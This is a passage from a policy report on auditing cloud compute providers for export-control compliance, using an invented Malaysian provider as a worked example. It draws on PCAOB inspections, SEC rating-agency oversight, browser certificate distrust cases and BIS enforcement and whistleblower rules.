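An auditor can also compare a provider with its own past. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 21% of the EY audits they examined in 2021, then in 46%, 37% and 28% over the next three years, and in 5% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. Something clearly changed, but the figures can't show whether it was EY or the inspectors. An auditor of compute could tell which by re-examining some of last year's files with this year's methods. Past results are also an unreliable baseline for a business that is changing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% in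 a year, so its auditor should compare rates, such as late approvals per 100 new customers, instead of raw counts.

Peer reviewers do the same job elsewhere, so an engineer from another provider would understand Selat's scheduler much faster than an accountant would. But when there are only three providers, the reviewer works for a rival and may expect a lenient review in return next year. The large US accounting firms used to review one another, and in January 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a favourable review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. It would be better for a bank's compliance staff to review Selat's customer checks and for engineers from a public supercomputing centre to review its scheduler.

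### Too few auditors for too few clients

Few people can both trace a shell company and read a scheduler's logs, and many of them already work for the companies that need auditing. Conflict-of-interest rules quickly narrow the choice further. Suppose BIS accredits six firms. One helped Selat write its customer checks, two sell it other consulting, and a fourth has just finished its term as Selat's auditor. That leaves two firms, and if one is busy, Selat's auditor can't be chosen at random.

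A specialist auditor would also depend heavily on each client. If it audits five providers for equal fees, each supplies 20% of its income. The SEC prohibits a credit rating agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Under a similar rule, a compute auditor charging equal fees would need at least 11 clients, and a country may not have that many providers.

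The limit affects small firms most. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, asked for a temporary exemption after a client requested an unexpectedly large number of ratings in late 2025. The SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the decision stifled competition and that a small agency's business is naturally more concentrated. The company has an interest in saying so, but the same fee is a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A similar limit on compute auditors could keep out the new firms that the market needs. If a central fund paid the fees and BIS assigned the work, as in the Gujarat experiment, a regulator could safely let a specialist earn more from each audit. The limit should then apply to consulting, where the client still chooses whom to pay.

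### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

An auditor who visits Selat in March and its competitor in April knows both companies' prices and idle capacity. If the auditor accidentally told the competitor that Selat had 1,500 idle chips, the competitor could time a price cut to take Selat's customers, or the two companies could avoid competing. US and EU competition law can treat an exchange of sensitive information as illegal even when the information passes through a third party.

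An old piece of US guidance gives an idea of what regulators considered safe. In 1996, the antitrust agencies told healthcare providers that they would not normally challenge a survey of prices if:

- a third party ran it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none supplied more than 25% of it.

The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so meeting its conditions no longer guarantees anything. The three Malaysian providers could not have met those conditions anyway.

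An auditor can reduce the risk by assigning different staff to competing clients, storing each client's files separately and making staff wait, perhaps a year, before they move between those teams. The auditor should collect past bills but not future prices or expansion plans, which an audit of customer checks rarely needs. Each report should go only to the provider it concerns and to the regulator. The auditor should not sell providers benchmarking studies that compare them with rivals. BIS can check whether the auditor follows these practices by asking for the log of who opened which files.

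An audit firm may be unable to assign a separate team to each provider if only four of its people understand schedulers. The same engineer could then test several providers' systems, with customer names and prices removed, while a different accountant checks each provider's bills.

These confidentiality rules shouldn't stop auditors from learning from each other's cases. If a front company fools Selat with forged accounts from a particular agent, the next provider's auditor should look for that agent. Selat's auditor can report the trick to BIS, which can warn everyone without revealing where it happened or how many chips were involved.

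### Rating agencies

When a regulator oversees only a few companies, its officials meet the same managers and lawyers every year, and the best jobs outside government may be at those companies. Over time the regulator may start to serve the industry instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Credit rating is a good place to look for capture, because three agencies have dominated the business throughout the SEC's supervision, with 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94% at the end of 2023.

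The law requires the SEC to examine every registered credit rating agency each year on eight subjects, including conflicts of interest, internal controls and the handling of complaints. There were ten agencies at the end of 2024. In that year's examinations, SEC staff made 25 findings at eight of them and classed three of the findings as material. In one material finding, an analyst at a large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. In another, someone involved in sales at a small agency discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, though the agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. The same small agency gave examiners a summary it had generated instead of the original records.

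Neither these findings nor the SEC's treatment of Egan-Jones suggests that the examiners had become lenient. Jarvis (2026), in *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*, reported that Egan-Jones had hired a former branch chief from the SEC office that examines it. Several weeks earlier, the SEC had ruled against recognising the firm's ratings of bonds and asset-backed securities. The hire could still be useful to Egan-Jones, since a former examiner knows what examiners look for.

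Anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to judge the SEC's work on credit rating agencies. Its report labels the large agencies "Large NRSRO #1" and so on, in random order. In 2023 and again in 2024, SEC staff found that a large agency had published incomplete rating histories, but readers can't tell whether it was the same agency both times. The labels don't hide much from the three large agencies, because each recognises its own entry and has only two candidates for each of the others.

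The SEC also shares its work with foreign regulators through "supervisory colleges", groups that each discuss one credit rating agency. The SEC chairs the one for Standard & Poor's, a European authority chairs Fitch's, and a British one chairs Moody's. Involving a second regulator makes it harder for a company to win over the first. This arrangement would be harder to apply to compute, because few other governments have comparable rules to enforce.

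### Accounting firms

Every year, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms that audit at least 100 listed companies. It inspects firms that audit fewer at least once every three years. In practice, six firms get annual inspections. Unlike the SEC, the PCAOB names the firms when it publishes its inspection results.

| | SEC: rating agencies | PCAOB: accounting firms |
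|---|---|---|
| Published | Findings by size of agency, agencies' responses to material ones, and whether they fixed older faults | Findings and each firm's response, by name |
| Withheld | The agencies' names | Criticisms of a firm's quality controls, unless it fails to fix them within 12 months; draft reports and firms' challenges to them |
| What outsiders can't tell | Whether the same agency repeats a fault | Whether officials dropped a finding before publication |

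The 12-month rule, set out in the PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG, gives firms a reason to repair their controls quietly. The PCAOB enforces it, and in 2026 published previously withheld parts of two older reports because the firms hadn't fixed the problems in time. A regulator of compute could copy the rule for security weaknesses. It would suit failures in customer checks less well, because suppliers would keep shipping chips to the provider for a year without knowing that its checks had failed.

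The PCAOB's latest results have led to a dispute about capture. They measure the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These are the combined figures for the Big Four, from Thomson Reuters and, for 2025, from Flook (2026):

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

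Kramer finds the last drop too large to believe, since the earlier trend pointed to 14% or 17%. He suspects that someone overruled the inspectors. In 2025 the reports on all four firms carried the same date, but in 2026 they were dated from 21 May to 22 July. EY's was the latest, and EY also had the steepest drop. The PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer could not establish whether they had stayed out of decisions about the firm. The SEC had also replaced most of the board and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing similar for this one.

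Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some facts count against it. The improvement began in 2024, before the new board arrived. The new chair took office in February 2026, so the new board could have changed the reports on the 2025 inspections but hardly the inspections themselves. The PCAOB also gave poor results to two smaller firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). But Kramer worries about favours to the largest firms, and harsh results for smaller ones are consistent with that.

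Outsiders can't answer the question because the law keeps draft reports and challenges secret. A regulator of compute could avoid this, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many findings it changed or dropped after the provider saw the draft, who made those decisions, and which officials withdrew because of past jobs. It could also keep examiners off audits of their former employers for a few years and rotate them among providers. This would be more practical than refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a provider, which would exclude most people who understand the technology.

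### Did publication improve conduct?

The PCAOB named the firms when it published inspection results throughout the six years in the table, yet the deficiency rate more than doubled before it fell. Publicity alone evidently doesn't produce steady improvement. Kramer credits pressure from inspections with making audits substantially better over the past two decades, but the PCAOB introduced inspections and publication together, so their effects are hard to separate.

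The rate is also an imperfect measure of conduct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, argues that inspectors choose particular audits and risk areas, so the results may not be comparable between firms or years. The profession has an interest in saying so, but some caution is justified. In 2025, inspectors examined 64 audits at each Big Four firm and found about eight deficient at KPMG and three at Deloitte. Readers who ranked KPMG last would be relying on a difference of about five audits, and a gap that wide would appear about one time in five even if the two firms were equally good and inspectors chose audits at random.

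The SEC's anonymous system also gets results, at least according to its staff, who judged that agencies had properly addressed most past recommendations. One small agency had not fixed a fault from 2022, and did nothing more after the staff told it that its first attempt was inadequate. Perhaps being examined every year matters more than publicity. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test, such as publishing some companies' results and withholding others', and a market with three large companies is too small for one.

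### Examining everyone every year

An advantage of having only a few firms to audit is that the regulator can examine all of them. BIS checks so few exports that an exporter could reasonably expect never to see an inspector. But a provider that gets a full audit every year can't expect to be missed, and the auditor will already know what the provider promised to fix.

The work is manageable. If a full audit takes five people three months, a team can do four a year, and 25 people could audit 20 providers a year. The auditors would still have to sample within each provider, as the PCAOB does, but they could read the file of every large customer.

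Spending all the audit effort on the largest providers would be a mistake. In the SEC's 2024 examinations, a small agency had the most findings. BDO and Grant Thornton had about four times the Big Four's deficiency rate. Smaller providers may be too numerous to fully audit every year, but a fixed three-year cycle like the PCAOB's would be predictable. If BIS instead picked a third of them at random each year, a provider would have a 30% chance of avoiding an audit for three years in a row. BIS could avoid both problems by auditing every small provider at least once every three years and adding random surprise audits, including of providers it had just audited.

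## Acting on what the audit finds

An auditor who returns every year can check whether a provider has fixed last year's faults, but only if someone described each fault precisely, agreed a remedy with the provider and set a deadline.

### From draft to closed case

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General sent BIS a draft of its China audit on 2 February 2026. BIS replied 95 days later, on 8 May, and the final report came out on 23 June. BIS then had 60 days to produce an action plan, even though it still disputed the main finding. A cloud provider can likewise start fixing a problem while it disputes that it is to blame.

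The finding had the four parts auditors normally use. The criterion was BIS guidance giving staff 10 days to submit a favourable check for closure and 5 days for any other. The condition was that 76 checks had missed those deadlines. The cause was that supervisors had no routine for tracking checks to closure. The effect was that staff had failed to open investigations after 5 checks and failed to put Chinese companies on the watch list after 13. The cause matters most for choosing a remedy. If the auditors had blamed careless staff, BIS might have responded with a training course, and supervisors would still not have known which checks were late.

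This timetable would be too slow for a serious breach at a cloud provider. In the 141 days between the draft and the final report, 900 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider should therefore contain the most serious faults as soon as the auditor has confirmed the facts, and settle the report's wording afterwards.

Auditors should grade a fault by the harm it could allow as well as the harm it has caused. If Selat's engineers routinely switch on machines before anyone checks who owns the customer, that is a major fault even if every customer so far has been harmless. A missing date on one form is minor. Altered records are critical however few chips they concern, because the auditor can no longer rely on the other records.

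### A finding against Selat

Suppose the auditor finishes work in July 2027 and has established that Selat's North and South sites are linked. The main finding might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Section 744.24 requires a licence to give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked ones. Existing services had until 17 February 2027 to get one |
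| Condition | From 18 February to 30 June, two subsidiaries of one Chinese group had 900 H100s, or 14,248,800 TPP. Selat had no licence and had not applied |
| Cause | Selat adds up compute by contract, not by corporate group. Its screening vendor had the wrong parent for the Thai company, and engineers linked the sites without telling compliance staff |
| Effect | The group had about 2.9 million chip-hours of unlicensed access, enough for roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation |
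| Open question | Neither subsidiary passed the threshold alone. BIS has to decide whether their chips count together |
| Grade | Critical |
| Selat's reply | Accepts the facts and the remedy, but disputes that the subsidiaries count together |
| Immediate remedy | Within 24 hours, let the customers save their work, then cut their combined access to 757 chips or fewer until BIS grants a licence |
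| Lasting remedy | Within 30 days, trace the ultimate parent of every corporate customer. Within 60 days, make the scheduler refuse any order that would take a group over the limit without a licence |
| Retest | After 90 days, and once more without notice within a year |

For the retest, as well as reading Selat's new procedure, the auditor should use a test system to create two dummy subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent and order 400 chips for each. The scheduler should reject the second order. If it doesn't, the case should go to a more senior official who can impose a sanction, since another 60-day extension would teach Selat that it can miss deadlines without penalty.

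Selat also needs a way to appeal the audit's factual findings, grade or remedy. The appeal should go to someone who didn't work on the audit, and the limit of 757 chips should stay in place until that person decides. A quick internal appeal matters because US export law exempts BIS from most of the court review that other agencies face.

If the auditor suspects that Selat's managers are helping a forbidden customer, it should report to BIS the same day without first sending them a draft, which would give them time to change the logs. The licence condition or contract should provide for this in advance, so that Selat can't sue for breach of confidence.

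BIS can then collect evidence from other sources before it approaches the company under investigation. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export violations, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, then visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive the following month.

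### What BIS can do to a provider

The maximum civil fine under US export law is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce and DOE*. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because, according to Baker McKenzie, the government skipped the 2026 inflation adjustment.

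In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making equipment, $252 million for sending about $126 million of machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Companies on that list can receive specified US-controlled goods only under licence. The fine was the maximum allowed, twice the value of the machines (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

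Two smaller cases look more like Selat's. Exyte paid $1.5 million over transfers within China to listed companies, and BIS would treat Selat's change of customers as a transfer within a country too. Lambda Research, a software company, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. Some arose because it kept offering a customer automatic updates after BIS had listed that customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). None of these companies was renting out compute, but a cloud provider that checks customers only when they sign up could make the same mistake as Lambda Research.

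Selat's maximum fine is unclear because "the value of the transaction" could mean the rent or the chips. At $5 per chip-hour, the rent for the 133 days was about $14.4 million, so the maximum would be twice that, or $28.7 million. If BIS counted the 900 chips at $50,000 each, the maximum would be $90 million. BIS might also struggle to collect from a Malaysian company with no US assets. JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* explains that BIS made prompt payment a condition of Exyte keeping any export licence. The same condition would work on Selat if it wanted more chips.

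BIS thinks the limits on fines are too low. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that they don't deter violators, and compared them with the limit for arms exports, about $1.2 million per violation. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Rep. Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. The bill passed a House committee 44–0 in April 2026. But the chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If breaking the rule earns a provider extra profit equal to 40% of the rent, a fine of twice the rent deters it only if it expects at least a 20% chance of being caught.

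Fines are only one kind of enforcement action. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* gives the counts below for fiscal year 2025.

| Measure | What it would do to Selat | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Put the violation on record | 455 letters |
| Civil fine | Cost up to twice the transaction's value | 53 administrative actions, $108 million in civil penalties |
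| Licence refusal or conditions | Block a delivery, or allow it only with, say, a yearly audit | BIS granted only 16 new licences to Entity List companies in the last three quarters |
| "Is informed" letter | Make named suppliers get a licence before shipping to Selat | New power under the November rule |
| Denial order | Bar Selat from taking part in US-controlled exports | 29 orders |
| Entity List | Make suppliers everywhere get a licence for the listed goods | 142 additions |

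The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. That gives Malaysia a reason to take its own action against Selat.

Under DORA, Europe's financial regulators can charge a supplier a daily penalty, which can total about 0.5% of its yearly revenue. If Selat earned $175 million a year, it would pay at most about $875,000. That is small compared with a US fine, but the penalty grows every day the supplier refuses to cooperate, so it works better for getting a missing document than for punishing a supplier that served a forbidden customer.

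A chip supplier may act sooner than any regulator. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that such a cut-off can come without public notice. If the supplier is wrong, the customer has nobody to appeal to. Meanwhile, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The investigation began no earlier than 2024, and the joint statement, issued in 2026, announced no charges.

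### When customers depend on the offender

BIS's stronger measures all work by stopping new deliveries. Putting Selat on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get parts and support, but it wouldn't switch off chips already in Johor. The problem is worse with a provider the size of Amazon or Microsoft, which may not believe the threat. Cutting off its chip supply would hurt thousands of innocent companies, and the provider knows that the government is aware of this.

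Browser makers faced a similar problem with the companies that issue website certificates. They had ended DigiNotar's business within weeks, but DigiNotar was small. Symantec was one of the largest issuers, selling certificates under its own name and as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust, RapidSSL and Equifax. gHacks' *Google* quotes Google's complaint that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about the weaknesses.

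Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced a gradual withdrawal of trust, agreed that July after a long public debate. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records the stages. Chrome first stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In spring 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest, and in October 2018 it rejected the rest. New certificates could come from systems run by an independent company while Symantec rebuilt its own. The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) reports that Symantec instead sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

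Customers had to replace certificates they had already paid for, and Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites would break in Chrome if they didn't. Some probably didn't know they depended on Symantec, because they had bought from one of its other brands.

Google was gentler with the customers of Entrust, another large issuer. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* reproduces the June 2024 statement in which Google accused Entrust of six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from 12 November, about four and a half months later, but existing ones would work until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) noted that customers could gain time by buying one more Entrust certificate before the deadline. Google also offered a setting that let website operators simulate the block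 in advance.

These threats were believable because Google could carry them out by updating its own browser, without permission from the issuer or a court. Customers could also buy replacement certificates from many other issuers, and the staged timetable meant they didn't all have to do so on the same day. After Symantec, no issuer could assume its size would protect it.

Compute customers would find it much harder to move. Suppose the three invented Malaysian providers, with 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000 H100s, each rent out about 80% of their chips and have 7.5% idle. If Selat, the smallest, closed, its customers would need 4,000 chips, and the other two providers would have about 7,100 free. If the largest closed, its customers would need 48,000 chips, and only 3,000 would be free. Moving the data is a smaller obstacle, since a petabyte takes about nine days to transfer at 10 gigabits per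 second and less than one day at 100. But a developer who wrote software for one provider's own chips, such as Google's, may have to adapt it before moving.

So a regulator could credibly threaten to close Selat, but a threat to close the largest provider would be credible only if the regulator gave others a year or more to build capacity. It could prepare for a closure by requiring large customers to keep an exit plan and rehearse it occasionally, much as Google let website operators test its block.

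Credential issuers are closer to the browser case. If Meridian failed an audit, its customers could apply to another issuer, and no chips would have to move. But the new issuer may need weeks to trace a company's owners, whereas a website can often get a new certificate in minutes. A hub that already accepted credentials from several issuers could stop accepting new credentials from Meridian and phase out the old ones, starting with those that nobody had checked properly.

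### Remedies short of a shutdown

A regulator that can't credibly close a provider needs sanctions it would actually use.

| Remedy | Cost to customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor who approves large orders | Slower approvals | The monitor may miss access that engineers grant by hand |
| Ban on new customers | None for existing customers | The provider can backdate a contract or hide a newcomer behind an old account |
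| Limit on capacity | Customers can't expand | A forbidden customer can still use chips below the limit |
| Planned migration | Moving costs and some interruption | Slow, and impossible if nobody has free chips |

A monitor seems enough at first for the finding against Selat, because the causes were poor records and communication. Every order above 100 chips could require the monitor's approval until Selat passed both retests. If Selat failed the first retest, BIS could also ban new customers. If managers had forged records, a monitor would be the wrong first step, since they could probably deceive the monitor too. In that case, BIS should ban new customers at once and start moving honest existing customers elsewhere.

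The ban on new customers resembles Google's refusal to trust certificates that Entrust issued after a deadline. Chrome used timestamps from independent public logs to establish when Entrust had issued a certificate, so Entrust couldn't evade the deadline by backdating it. If Selat had begun making nightly commitments to its customer records before the ban, those commitments would serve the same purpose.

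BIS already uses one kind of graduated threat. Applied Materials received a three-year suspended denial order, which BIS can activate if the company breaks its settlement, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays 252 Million Penalty Export Violations Involving SMIC*. The company must also carry out two internal audits. Suspending a penalty is a good idea, but a denial order against such an important equipment maker would disrupt chip factories around the world, so the company may doubt that BIS would activate it. A smaller suspended sanction might deter a large cloud provider more effectively, such as halving its new chip deliveries for six months if it failed a retest. Given the evidence from Gujarat, an outside auditor whom the provider didn't choose should do the audits.

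### Whistleblowers and self-disclosure

An employee can often report a breach long before an auditor finds it. The U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people between 10% and 30% of any export fine collected as a result of their original information. Foreigners could claim an award, and anyone could report anonymously. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and an employee who lost a job for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version a month earlier.

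The model for an export-control whistleblower programme is the SEC's, which has paid out more than $2.2 billion, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025). Grunewald sees companies with no US presence as the main difficulty, because they may be unable or unwilling to pay a fine. If no fine is collected, there is no reward, so an employee of Selat might take a serious risk for nothing. A US court order to give the employee their job back may also have little effect in Johor. BIS could make a ban on retaliation a licence condition, and Congress could let BIS pay a fixed reward when it can't collect a fine.

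The bill also restricts rewards for people who learned of a violation through compliance work or internal audits. The restriction is meant to stop them from profiting from problems they are paid to fix, but they often know the most. They could still claim a reward 120 days after reporting the problem internally, or sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that its conduct would cause significant financial harm. The exception for financial harm suits bank fraud better than a forbidden training run, which may cause none. An accredited auditor should have a duty to report serious breaches at once, with or without a reward.

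Companies also need a reason to report themselves. Mondaq's *BIS’s 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) finds that prompt disclosure still earns meaningful credit, even in cases about semiconductors and China. How much credit a company needs depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If disclosure halves the fine, a company minimizing its expected fine will report itself only if it puts that chance above 50%. If it puts the chance at 20%, the discount has to be more than 80%. Better audits raise the chance of being caught, so the regulator can offer a smaller discount and still get as much disclosure.

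A workable rule would waive the fine for an honest mistake that a provider reports within, say, 30 days of discovering it and before the auditor asks for the file. The provider would still have to cut off the customer and fix the cause. Deliberate violations should get a reduced fine at most, or a provider could rent to a forbidden customer for a year and then confess to escape the fine. The regulator should publish self-reported faults separately from those auditors found, so a provider doesn't look worse than its rivals for having searched harder.

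### Does the audit programme work?

The most direct test of an audit programme is how many faults it misses. When a whistleblower, a journalist or BIS discovers a breach at a provider that has passed an audit, someone should establish whether the fault existed at the time of the audit. If it did, either the scope or sample was too small to include the relevant files, or the auditor read them and wrongly cleared them. A low count of missed faults isn't reassuring by itself, because it may mean that nobody has searched since the audit.

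Back-checks give an earlier estimate. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 faults in a set of files, a second auditor working independently finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If that rate holds for all faults, then:

**Estimated total = 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15**

Together the auditors found 14 faults, so about one remains undetected. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for any auditor to find. For example, a well-made front company would probably fool both auditors. The programme should therefore also plant invented customers and report what share of them the auditors catch.

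BIS should track how many days providers take to contain a critical fault, how many remedies fail their first retest, how many faults return within two years, and how many accusations turn out to be false.

Total fines are a poor measure of enforcement because one large case can account for most of them. Peters told Congress that export enforcement had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, not counting forfeitures. But $95 million of that year's $108 million in civil penalties came from one company, Cadence Design Systems. The other 52 actions brought in $13 million.
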